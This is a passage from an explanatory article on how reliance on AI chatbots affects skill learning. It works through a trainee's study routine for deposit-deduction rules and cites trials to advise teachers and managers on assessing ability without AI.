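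On Thursday she writes from memory, "A tenant pays for the useful life that the damage took away, not for a new replacement." If she can only write "you can't charge the full price", she has remembered the result but not the reason, and she will be stuck when the damaged item is a blind. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a biology course with a similar step, in which students had to explain each answer and rate their confidence before GPT-4o gave feedback. Many said they carried the habit into their real exams, but these self-reports don't show that they scored higher.

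Monday's test should use new examples, such as a six-year-old blind that cost 160 and lasts eight years, for which the tenant owes 40. It should also include a few of the chatbot's true and false answers for her to accept or flag, as in her error-spotting test. She marks everything against the ordinance and keeps only Monday's scores, because Tuesday's depend on the hints.

Nobody has tested this routine as a whole. The evidence from the trials is strongest for doing some of the work without the AI and much weaker for the exact timing. The six-week interval roughly matches the delay in Barcaui's study, and she should shorten it if she keeps forgetting things before the test.

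When she is short of time, she should practise one problem properly instead of rushing three. She doesn't need the routine for tasks she is happy to leave to the chatbot for good, such as fixing the grammar in her letters.

### What a teacher or employer would change

The first change is to stop treating AI-assisted work as a measure of ability. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had used help did worse than predicted from their performance while it was available. The unsupervised tests in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* suggest that homework scores and polished first drafts can mislead teachers and managers in the same way. They can judge ability better with a short supervised task, done without AI some weeks after the training.

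Whoever sets a test without AI should announce it in advance. Yao points out that such a test could work by separating people who already practise well from those who don't, or by giving everyone a reason to practise, and that the Codeforces data can't show which. Only the second would help a trainee who copies answers, and only if the trainee knows the test is coming. Yao also cites a 2026 committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment forbids it.

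Even good tools need to be built into the task. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students asked for optional AI help on 1 percent of their drafts. When the task instead took them through the feedback and had them choose suggestions to act on, they made about 0.6 more revisions per piece of work. Like Alsaiari and colleagues' trial, this study measured revisions, not learning, but students can't learn from feedback they never open. A manager might therefore have trainees submit their own first attempt, the hint they received and their second attempt together.

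The AI can also act as a critic. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. A letting agency could have trainees write deposit letters themselves and ask the chatbot only for criticism, as long as someone who knows the ordinance also checks that criticism.

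Managers should look at individual results as well as the average. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. A manager who looked only at the average would miss the juniors who needed to practise without the assistant.
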